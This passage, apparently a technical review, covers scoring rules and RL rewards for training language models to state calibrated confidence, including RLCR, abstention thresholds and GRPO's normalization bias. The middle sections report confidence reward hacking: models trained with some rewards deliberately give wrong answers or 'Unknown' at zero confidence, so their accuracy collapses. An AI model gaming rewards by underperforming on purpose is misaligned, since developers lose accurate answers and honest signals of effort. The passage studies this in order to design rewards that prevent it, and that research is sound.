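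The incentive to report 0 also applies to some events with probabilities above the floor. With a floor of 0.001, reporting 0 scores better on average than reporting the true probability for every event with a probability below about 0.0027. With a floor of 0.01, that limit rises to about 0.027. The average gain is tiny, about 0.0005 in the example above, and hardly matters for ordinary questions. But it trains a model to report rare events as impossible, which defeats a main purpose of choosing the log score.

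Clipping the report works better for yes/no questions. The code moves any report outside the range from 0.001 to 0.999 to the nearest end of that range, then applies the log score whether or not the event happens. A report of 0 therefore scores the same as an honest report of 0.0005, because both count as 0.001. The clipped rule is still proper, but not strictly proper, because it treats all reports below 0.001 alike. The Brier score is bounded, so it doesn't need clipping.

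Restricting the model to whole percentages raises a similar issue. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for the rewards it studies, the best report is the allowed value just above or just below the true probability. Which one is best depends on the scoring rule. For an event with a 0.3% chance, the best report is 0% under the Brier score but 1% under the log score, because reporting 0% risks an infinite loss.

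### Adjustments that break a proper rule

A proper scoring rule stays proper if you multiply it by a positive constant or add an amount that depends only on the outcome, but not if you multiply it by a factor that varies with the outcome.

If few of the events in a dataset happened, a developer might count those ten times as heavily. Under any strictly proper rule, giving the events that happen a weight of w changes the best report from the true probability p to wp/(wp + 1 − p). With a weight of 10, the best report for a true probability of 10% is 53%. Changing the threshold weights instead gives rare events more influence without this distortion.

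Dividing the model's score by that of a benchmark forecast, such as a market price, carries the same danger. Subtracting the benchmark's score is harmless, because the model's report does not affect the amount subtracted. Suppose the market correctly gives an event a 20% chance, and the reward is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. The market's score is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not, so the division multiplies the model's loss by about 1.6 in the first case and by 25 in the second. The model then maximizes its expected reward by reporting about 1.5% instead of 20%. Meteorologists use such ratios, called skill scores, to compare forecasts made in different places and seasons. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, although for the Brier score the benefit of misreporting fades when the ratio uses averages over many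 independent forecasts.

### Questions with several outcomes

The log, Brier and spherical scores all remain strictly proper for an election with several candidates, where the model reports a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The log score is still the logarithm of the probability given to the winner. The Brier score on its original scale sums the squared errors over all candidates. Its expected value exceeds the unavoidable minimum by the sum of (p_k − r_k)², where p_k is the true probability of candidate k and r_k is the reported one. The spherical score divides the winner's reported probability by the square root of the sum of the squared reported probabilities.

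With three or more outcomes, the log score and the Brier score differ in how they treat forecasts for the losing candidates. Suppose candidate A wins. One forecast gave A 60%, B 40% and C 0%, and another gave A 60% and B and C 20% each. The log score rates the two equally. The Brier score is 0.32 for the first and 0.24 for the second, because squaring penalizes one large error on a loser more than two small ones.

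José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, under regularity conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. He also argued that only the probability a scientist gives to values very near the truth should count. Atmospheric scientists disagreed and proposed rules that account for how far the forecast was from the outcome. Bernardo's position is reasonable for an election between unrelated candidates, where it is hard to say what a near miss would be. The atmospheric scientists have the better case for temperatures or sales figures, since a forecast centred one degree from the truth is more useful than one centred fifteen degrees away.

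### Forecasts of a number

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to numerical quantities. The model states a distribution, which one can describe by F(x), the probability that the quantity will be x or less. For each x there is then a yes/no question, namely whether the quantity turned out to be at most x. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores of all these questions:

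CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the observed value y is at most x, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the rule is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

An equivalent formula works with draws from the distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance between a forecast's draws and the observation, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives equal chances to temperatures of 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and the thermometer shows 21. The average distance from the observation is 1.67 degrees and the average distance between two draws is 1.78, so the CRPS is 1.67 minus 0.89, or 0.78 degrees. A single forecast of 20 would have scored 1, because the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error. Without the term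 for the distance between draws, training would push all the draws toward the median, and the forecast would no longer show any uncertainty.

In training, a few draws usually represent the full distribution, so the code has to compare each draw only with the others. A draw's distance from itself is 0, and including these zeros understates the spread and trains the model to make its forecasts too narrow.

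Numerical forecasts can also be given a log score, based on the height of the forecast's density curve at the observed value, but it penalizes surprising outcomes far more heavily than the CRPS does. If a model forecasts a bell curve centred on 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, and the temperature is 25, the CRPS is 4.4 and the log loss is 13.4. At 30 degrees, the CRPS is 9.4 and the log loss is 50.9. A forecaster can also exploit the log score when the recorded values are round numbers, by placing very tall, thin spikes of density on exactly those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up in a 2005 forecasting competition.

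Another formula penalizes both error and vagueness by adding the forecast's variance to the squared distance between the forecast's mean and the observation. This rule is improper because the model can lower its expected loss by reporting a variance of zero, whatever the real uncertainty.

Meteorologists use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) more than any other rule for real-valued quantities, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that researchers increasingly use it to train models as well as test them. One reason is that some neural networks turn random noise into possible weather states without providing a formula for the density. This makes the log score hard to compute, whereas the CRPS needs only the generated states. Their examples include generative models that correct the output of conventional weather simulations. They also cite a theoretical result that when a model learns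 a whole distribution with the CRPS, its error can shrink as quickly with more data as it does when learning to predict a single number.

Average scores under proper scoring rules are a poor test of how well a model predicts extreme values. For any distribution, another with a quite different tail can score almost equally well on average under a given proper rule. A model with a good average score may therefore still have the wrong probabilities for a once-in-a-century flood.

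### One optimum, different models

If a model could express any probability, had unlimited data and trained perfectly, every strictly proper rule would lead it to the same forecasts. In practice some error remains, and the rule affects which errors the model makes. In the 70% example, suppose a model can report only 0.5 or 0.9. In the long run, 0.5 gets the better average log score, 0.9 gets the better average spherical score, and the two get the same average Brier score. Because these are long-run averages, more data would not change the rankings.

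Strictly proper scoring rules lead to different forecasts when a model has to trade accuracy on some events against accuracy on others. The log score then favours accuracy on very unlikely and nearly certain events. But if a model's limitation is that it can't tell events with a 10% chance from equally common events with a 50% chance, every strictly proper rule leads it to report 30% for both.

The classical argument for using the log score when data is limited is that it uses the data efficiently. Minimizing the log loss is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard method of statistical estimation, and under mild conditions no method gives more accurate estimates from a large sample. However, this result assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly, which nobody can guarantee for a language model forecasting world events.

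The log score is also easier to optimize when a program computes the gradient directly. Suppose a classifier applies the logistic function to a number z to get a probability, and it reports 0.99 for an event that does not happen. The slope of the loss with respect to z is 0.99 for the log score but only about 0.02 for the Brier score, so the log score corrects the confident mistake much more strongly. In policy-gradient training, this sensitivity to confident mistakes also makes the updates noisier, so the better choice may depend on the training method.

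Damani and colleagues trained two classifiers to predict whether a language model's answers on HotpotQA were right, one with the log loss and one with the Brier loss. On HotpotQA the two were nearly equal, with Brier scores of 0.22 each and calibration errors of 0.07 and 0.09. On six unfamiliar datasets, the classifier trained with the log loss had a lower calibration error, 0.24 against 0.33, and a better average Brier score, 0.27 against 0.32, even though the other classifier had been trained on the Brier loss. It was slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. One pair of classifiers is weak evidence for a general rule.

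Tan and colleagues instead deliberately choose which way the remaining errors lean. They compare how much expected reward a model loses by overstating its confidence in an answer with how much it loses by understating it by the same amount. For the Brier score, the two losses are equal. One of their alternatives gives a reward of c for a right answer stated with confidence c, and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05, so a model that can't hit 0.7 exactly does better to err on the low side. Another of their rewards penalizes understatement more. In experiments on HotpotQA and mathematics problems, the trained models tended to lean in the predicted directions relative to one another, even though the same honest report maximizes the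 expected value of all the strictly proper rewards.

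## Rewarding an answer and its confidence together

When a model chooses the answer it is scored on, the reward has to favour both the answer most likely to be right and an honest probability that it is right. A proper scoring rule alone is not enough, because the chance of being right is much easier to estimate accurately for some answers than for others.

### When a guess costs nothing

If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 more on average than "I don't know". This reward also doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately.

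Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with this reward on HotpotQA and then asked it for its confidence in each answer. Nearly all its confidences were between 0.9 and 1. On six datasets it had not trained on, only about 30% of its answers with a confidence of 0.8 to 0.9 were right. It looked well calibrated on one of the six, CommonsenseQA, but only because about 90% of its answers there were right.

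### When a wrong answer is the safest answer

Using the negative Brier score as the whole reward has the opposite defect. A model can get the maximum reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0, while an attempt with probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average if the model honestly reports a confidence of p.

Damani and colleagues continued training their accuracy-trained model on the Brier score alone. The model's accuracy fell from 63% to 0%. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and so received perfect calibration scores.

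One way to prevent this is to apply the Brier reward only to the text after the answer, so that training changes how the model judges its answers but not how it produces them. In the same study, this kept accuracy at 62% and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.08. But the AUROC was only 0.53, so the confidences hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Correctness minus squared error

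The team's main proposal, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), adds the two rewards together. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the stated confidence. The reward is

R = y − (c − y)²

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. At a confidence of 0.3, the rewards are 0.51 for a right answer and −0.09 for a wrong one.

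For any given answer, the first term does not depend on c, so the best confidence is still the true probability p. The first term is then worth p on average and the Brier penalty costs p(1 − p), which leaves

p − p(1 − p) = p²

Because p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0, which is less than any honest attempt earns on average.

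This result depends on the weight of each term. The table shows the expected reward of an honest attempt under five reward functions. The last two columns show the results with the Brier penalty doubled or replaced by the log score. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier only | RLCR | Correctness and double Brier | Correctness and log score |
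|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the doubled Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the attempt has less than a 50% chance of being right. With the log score, this threshold is about 65%. The model may therefore answer wrongly on purpose, or abstain where abstaining counts as wrong, because it can then state an accurate confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

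### What RLCR training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering a question requires two particular paragraphs. The team kept both for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. An additional reward for following this format had the same weight as the calibration reward.

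The table compares RLCR with the alternatives the team tried. The HotpotQA test questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, and the last two columns are averages over the six unfamiliar datasets.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
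| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness and log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.68 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Brier, on text after the answer | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 52.8% | 0.25 |
| Half a point for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54.0% | 0.35 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The trained model's confidences covered the whole range from 0 to 1, so it had not simply learned to state its average accuracy every time. On unfamiliar datasets its ECE was 0.21, which is still large but less than half that of the model trained on correctness alone. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.40 on those datasets, so training on correctness alone had made calibration worse.

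The result also held for mathematics problems, where accuracy was almost unchanged (72.7% against 72.9%) and the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On HotpotQA, the ECE of two other models also fell, from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

Training with the reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration, though the written analysis also contributes. When the team told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its responses became less than half as long. When they prompted the correctness-only model to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

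Accurate confidences can also improve accuracy. If the RLCR model answers a question several times, one can weight each answer's vote by its stated confidence. In the team's tests, this weighted vote was right more often than a simple majority vote.

### Conditions for a reward that cannot be hacked this way

Tan and colleagues extend the analysis to rewards in which the bonus for a right answer may itself depend on the confidence. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Both functions must be smooth. The paper proves that honest confidence and best effort are always among the model's best strategies if and only if three conditions hold:

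1. At every confidence c, c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c) = 0.
2. As c rises, f never falls and g never rises.
3. As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

Under the first two conditions, reporting confidence honestly maximizes the expected reward. If f is also strictly increasing for confidences between 0 and 1, only the honest confidence maximizes it, and a better chance of being right always brings a higher expected reward.

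The third condition rules out deliberate mistakes. A model with honest confidence earns E(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p) on average. If one differentiates this, the terms containing f′ and g′ cancel because of the first condition, and what remains is

E′(p) = f(p) − g(p)

The expected reward E(p) therefore rises with p, the chance of being right, as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. The gap between the two rewards is smallest at a confidence of 0, because f never falls and g never rises, so a designer only has to check that the gap is positive there. Wherever E(p) falls as p rises, a model can gain by writing nonsense on some attempts, because this lowers its chance of being right.

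RLCR passes the check exactly, with f(0) = g(0) = 0. With the doubled Brier penalty, a right answer with a confidence of 0 gets −1 while a wrong one gets 0, so that reward fails. Any multiple of the Brier penalty greater than 1 fails for the same reason. The log score fails at any weight, because its penalty for a right answer with a confidence near 0 is unbounded. (The reward that counts only correctness passes, but it is indifferent to what confidence the model states.)

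A designer can still use the log score by setting a minimum confidence. Tan and colleagues show that if the log term has a weight of about 0.19, best effort is optimal for every answer with more than a 1 in 203 chance of being right. Clipping confidences to at least 1/203 removes the incentive to do worse on the remaining answers.

### Hacking in experiments

Damani and colleagues first demonstrated the problem in a game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right. When trained with RLCR, it predicted 34% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. When the reward combined correctness with the log score, it soon learned to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 almost every time, and its accuracy fell to 0. But on HotpotQA, the team saw no sign of hacking with the same reward, only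 the modest loss of accuracy in the table above.

Tan and colleagues found reward hacking on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct on a version of HotpotQA with two source passages removed at random, which left some questions without the information needed to answer them. The table shows the model's accuracy by difficulty.

| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
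| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and 0.19 × log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier penalty, the model gave about a sixth fewer right answers on easy questions and less than half as many on hard ones, as one would expect if it gave up when its chances were low. The log score reduced right answers more, in line with its higher limit of 65%. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

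The theory predicts which rewards a model can hack, but not whether it will learn to do so in a particular training run. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult math problems, both hackable rewards reduced accuracy to about zero at every difficulty, although the model rewarded only for correctness solved 53% of the easy problems. On BigMath, another math set, the doubled Brier penalty had almost no effect, even on hard problems that the model solved only about 32% of the time. The two studies' different results for the log score on HotpotQA are also unexplained. Both teams trained on questions with missing passages, so that alone can't account for the difference. Damani and colleagues suspect that the data and model size both matter, and their model was more than twice as large as the other team's.

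Partial hacking can be hard to notice. If a model improves on easy questions while giving up on hard ones, its overall accuracy may still rise. A developer can catch this by tracking accuracy separately for each level of difficulty, along with the share of answers such as "Unknown". (A later section covers other forms of reward hacking.)

### Penalties that make abstaining worthwhile

Another way to discourage guessing is to let the model abstain and to penalize wrong answers. Tan and colleagues build on a scheme that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. A right answer gets 1, abstaining gets 0, and a wrong answer gets −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold the designer chooses. For a model with a chance p of being right, answering is worth

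p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. If t is 0, a wrong answer loses nothing, so the model again has an incentive to guess.

Training with a single threshold teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below that value. Damani and colleagues tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. When they then told the trained model to answer every question and state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much better than 0.37 for the model rewarded only for correctness. They also warn that a model may learn to abstain on difficult questions,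 which leaves no right answers to reinforce.

Combining many thresholds solves the first of these problems. Suppose the model states a confidence c, and the training code treats it as having answered at every threshold below c and abstained at every threshold above c. If w(t) is the weight of threshold t, the total rewards are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a right answer

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong answer

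With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the first integral is 2c − c² and the second expression is −c². These are the RLCR rewards, so training with RLCR amounts to setting the abstention quiz at all thresholds at once, with more weight on the low ones. (The previous section described the Brier score as weighting all thresholds equally. The extra factor of 1 − t appears here because a right answer gets 1 at every threshold.)

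Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their three conditions has this form, apart from a constant added for right answers and another for wrong ones. The constant for right answers must be at least as large as the one for wrong answers.

### A range from overconfident to underconfident

Different weights give a range of rewards that all discourage deliberate mistakes but differ in how severely they punish confident mistakes. The correctness-only reward is at one end and has no penalty for overconfidence. The Overconfidence-k family comes next, with weights proportional to (1 − t)/(1 + kt). A larger k puts more of the weight on low thresholds and brings the reward closer to counting correctness alone. RLCR is in the middle, followed by the Underconfidence-k family, with weights proportional to (1 − t)/(1 + k(1 − t)). The reward at the far end weights all thresholds equally. It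 is the reward from the previous section that gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

The rewards differ most for confident mistakes. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99 receives a penalty of 0.17 under Overconfidence-1000, 0.98 under RLCR and 3.62 under the equal-weight reward.

In Tan and colleagues' experiments on BigMath, the models trained with correctness only or with Overconfidence-1000 were overconfident, while those trained with RLCR or with equal weights were well calibrated. The "underconfident" end of the range is therefore underconfident only relative to the other end. The same trend appeared on other datasets and with two other models, except for Qwen 3 (4B) on DeepMath-103K, where many responses had an invalid format.

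The equal-weight reward meets all three conditions, but it may make learning to answer harder. On easy DeepMath-103K problems, the Qwen 2.5 model trained with it reached 33% accuracy, compared with 51% with RLCR, possibly because it gives little reward for attempting hard questions. At a 30% chance of being right, an attempt with honestly reported confidence receives an average reward of 0.05, compared with 0.09 under RLCR and 0.30 when only correctness counts.

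### Encouraging guesses about the future

Giving little reward for unlikely answers matters more in forecasting, where even the best available answer is often unlikely to be right. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* compares three rewards tested while developing OpenForecaster8B, a model trained on the paper's OpenForesight questions. The first counted only accuracy. The second, which the paper calls the Brier score, is the same as RLCR's. The third was the second plus another point for a right answer, so correctness counted twice.

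Training on accuracy alone produced confidences so poor that the model would have scored better by always stating zero confidence. RLCR corrected the confidences, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. The combined reward cut this to about 4% and gave higher accuracy with an equally good Brier score. The validation set is too small to measure the gain in accuracy precisely, but the drop in "Unknown" answers is too large to be due to chance.

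Answering "Unknown" was not the best strategy under RLCR, because even an unlikely guess earns slightly more than 0 on average. But a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns an average of only 0.0025, which is easily lost in the noise of training. At a stated confidence c, RLCR gives a right answer 2c more than a wrong one, which is 0.1 when c is 5%. The researchers argue that such a weak signal discourages the model from exploring possible answers. The extra point for a right answer raises the difference to 1.1 and the average reward for the guess to 0.0525. In theory, it does not change the incentive to state confidence honestly, because it does not depend on c.

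For yes/no questions, where the model does not choose the event, the team used the Brier score without a bonus for correctness.

Whether a model should guess when it lacks information depends partly on its users. A doctor may prefer "not enough information" to a diagnosis with a 10% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues leave open whether the model should state with full confidence that the information is missing or offer a guess with very low confidence. Training the model to guess and state its confidence lets developers choose an abstention threshold later. For example, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* suggests replacing any answer with a probability below 0.1 with "I do not know". Such a threshold works only if the confidences are reliable on the questions users ask. In that paper, training on forecasting questions also improved calibration on three general tests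 of knowledge and reasoning.

### Several answers, each with its own confidence

A single answer and its confidence don't show how likely the alternatives are. Sampling the model repeatedly can produce confidences for other answers, but these may be inconsistent with each other. When Damani and colleagues added up the RLCR model's average confidence in each different answer to the same question, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA, as they should be when only one answer can be right. On unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1.

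Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train the model to write several different answers in one response, each with a confidence. For K answers, the reward is

R = Σ yᵢ − (1/K) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and cᵢ is its confidence. With one answer this is RLCR. With three, each right answer still adds a full point, but each squared error counts only a third as much. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right therefore adds 0.23 on average, so the model again has no reason to include deliberate mistakes.

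The team trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at a time and compared it with three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses can count as correct, the three-answer model averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses, against 0.65 for the single-answer model, and used less than 40% as many tokens. But its first diagnosis was correct 43% of the time, against 55% for the single-answer model. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, its first answer was correct more often than the single-answer model's, 48% of the time against 27%.

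On DDXPlus, the two models' first answers were about equally well calibrated. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the first answer was less well calibrated in the model that gave three answers, with an ECE of 0.31 against 0.13 for the other model. Puri and colleagues traced this to the model's tendency to give three confidences that add up to 1. All three answers were wrong for more than 70% of these questions, so the total should usually have been well below 1. The reward penalized the excess, but the model rarely produced lower totals during training and so did not learn to use them.

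## Turning scores into weight updates

A scoring rule gives each forecast a number, which the training code uses to update the weights. The code can calculate the update directly with calculus if the model's probability is a smooth function of its weights. But when the model writes its probability as text after sampled reasoning, the code has to estimate the update from a few samples. One common step in that estimate can make the model overconfident, even if the scoring rule is strictly proper.

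### When the score can serve as the loss

A classifier computes a number for each option and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. A tiny change in a weight might move a probability from 0.800 to 0.801, which changes the Brier or log score. A program can compute the slope of the score with respect to each weight and adjust the weights to lower the loss. *Narrow Decision Models* recommends this method, and *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) also uses it. Both minimize the sum of the log loss and the Brier score.

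SanSi also does extra computation before it answers, without writing any text. It runs the same 24 layers eight times and reads a probability for each option after every pass, so training can backpropagate through all eight passes. On 10,027 test decisions, it was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the same base model trained and run with one pass. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09, compared with 0.14 for the one-pass model.

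A model that writes out its reasoning and then "0.8" is different. Let o be a complete response, π(o) the model's probability of writing it, and r(o) the number at its end. The expected reward for outcome y is

J = Σ π(o) S(r(o), y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The number at the end of a given text is fixed, so the weights affect only π(o). A small change of the weights can't turn a written 0.80 into 0.801; it can only make some texts more likely and others less. Since ∇π = π∇log π, the gradient is

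∇J = E[S(r(o), y) ∇log π(o)]

This is the policy gradient from the opening section, without a baseline. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so the code samples some. If the model wrote no reasoning and only chose among 99 percentages, a program could compute the sum exactly. The sampled reasoning, more than the written number, makes reinforcement learning necessary.

The two methods can also be combined. A model can reason in sampled text and then give its forecast through the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. Training the reasoning still requires a policy gradient, but the program can compute the gradient of the final probability directly.

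### Correctness minus the stated probability

The opening section showed that the two methods are exactly linked for a model that outputs probabilities over a fixed list of options. Rewarding a sampled option with its correctness minus its stated probability gives an expected update equal to half the Brier gradient. For a yes/no question where the model puts probability p on yes and the true probability is q, that update is 2(q − p)∇p, which is zero when p = q.

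With a reward of 1 for a right option and 0 for a wrong one, the expected update is (2q − 1)∇p. If q is 0.7, this update keeps raising p past 0.7 until the model always picks yes. Subtracting the stated probability from the reward prevents this.

The code has to treat the subtracted probability as a constant. If the program also differentiates the reward, the expected update becomes (2q + 1 − 4p)∇p, and p settles at (2q + 1)/4. If the true probability q is 0.7, the model would learn to report 0.6.

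### From rewards to advantages

For written forecasts, the code compares each rollout's reward with a baseline to compute the rollout's advantage. Bereket and Leskovec compared four ways of doing this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. In the table, Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts for the same question, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

| Method | Advantage of rollout i | Expected update |
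|---|---|---|
| Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) | Rᵢ − V, where V is a second model's estimate of the reward | Unbiased |
| REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) | Rᵢ − mean of the other rewards | Unbiased |
| GRPO without normalization | Rᵢ − mean of all G rewards | Right direction, smaller by a factor of (G − 1)/G |
| GRPO | (Rᵢ − mean of all G rewards) / (standard deviation + ε) | Biased |

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the rollout being scored. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so an equal push on every response cancels out on average. PPO uses a second model to supply the baseline, while the other methods take it from the group.

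The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, but this only shrinks the advantage. With four rollouts, every advantage is three quarters of its RLOO value, which has the same effect as a lower learning rate.

All the rollouts in a group are scored against the same outcome, so their rewards tend to rise and fall together. Ye and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the direction of the average update for any group of two or more, because the rollouts are still independent samples given the outcome.

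Suppose four rollouts on the Real Madrid question report 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, and the team does not win. With a reward of one minus the Brier score, the advantages are:

| Report | Reward | RLOO | GRPO without normalization | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.260 | 0.195 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.047 | 0.035 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | −0.473 | −0.355 | −1.67 |

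The last three columns are multiples of one another, so on this one group the methods differ only in step size. Over many groups they differ in more than step size, because GRPO's divisor varies between questions and, for the same question, between the two outcomes.

### How normalization favours an exaggerated report

Take an event with a true probability of 0.7 and two rollouts that report 0.7 and 0.9. The reward is the negative Brier score.

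| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reporting 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for reporting 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of 0.9 without normalization | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of 0.9 with normalization | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without normalization, the report of 0.9 gains a little when the event happens and loses four times as much when it does not. The average is −0.02, so training makes the exaggerated report less likely.

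With normalization, the code divides by the standard deviation of the two rewards, which is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not. The small gain and the large loss both become 1. The report of 0.9 wins 70% of the time and loses 30% of the time, for an average advantage of +0.4, and training makes it more likely although the scoring rule is proper. (Some programs compute the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G, which gives +0.28.)

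Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that normalization in a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. The higher report scores better exactly when the event happens, so its average advantage is 2p − 1 whatever the two reports are. If the true probability is 0.7, a report of 0.99 paired with 0.98 gets an average advantage of +0.4, the same as the higher report in any other pair. Switching to the log or spherical score doesn't change this, because the higher report wins in the same cases.

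An ε above 0.128 would prevent the reversal in this example, but that is close to the larger of the two standard deviations. Ye and colleagues set ε to 0.000001 in their test of normalization.

PPO avoids the problem, but its updates are noisier. Suppose its second model correctly predicts an average reward of −0.23. If the event does not happen, the advantages are −0.26 for the report of 0.7 and −0.58 for 0.9, so the update makes even the honest report less likely. If the event happens, both advantages are positive. The average advantage for 0.9 is again −0.02. A group mean gives the same average with less noise, because a surprising outcome lowers the baseline along with the rewards.

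### Testing the four methods

In August 2025, Bereket and Leskovec published two experiments with the log score as the reward. The first used artificial data, so that they knew the true probabilities. They simulated 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories and gave each category a random rate of yes answers between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a table that sampled one of 99 reported probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category.

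In the second, they trained the language model Qwen3-4B on results from a biological screen. Researchers had used the gene-editing technique CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes one at a time and measured how cells responded. The model had to output a probability from 1% to 99% that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. Half of the examples were positive, and the test genes did not appear in training.

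| Method | ECE, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | ECE, CRISPR | AUROC, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without normalization | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic data, GRPO learned to report 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. Its calibration error of 0.24 is about what reporting only these two values produces when true rates are spread evenly. Its AUROC fell because a model that reports only two values can't rank a 95% category above a 60% one. A developer who tracked only accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, would have missed the problem because all four methods scored nearly the same, about 75% on the synthetic data and 67% to 68% on the CRISPR data.

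The CRISPR result probably somewhat overstates the error a careful developer would get from GRPO. The researchers chose the best checkpoint for the other three methods but evaluated GRPO late in training, after its validation reward had been falling for some time, to see where it would end up. The synthetic experiment doesn't have this problem, and it shows that normalization alone can produce the overconfidence.

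### Why the overconfidence grows

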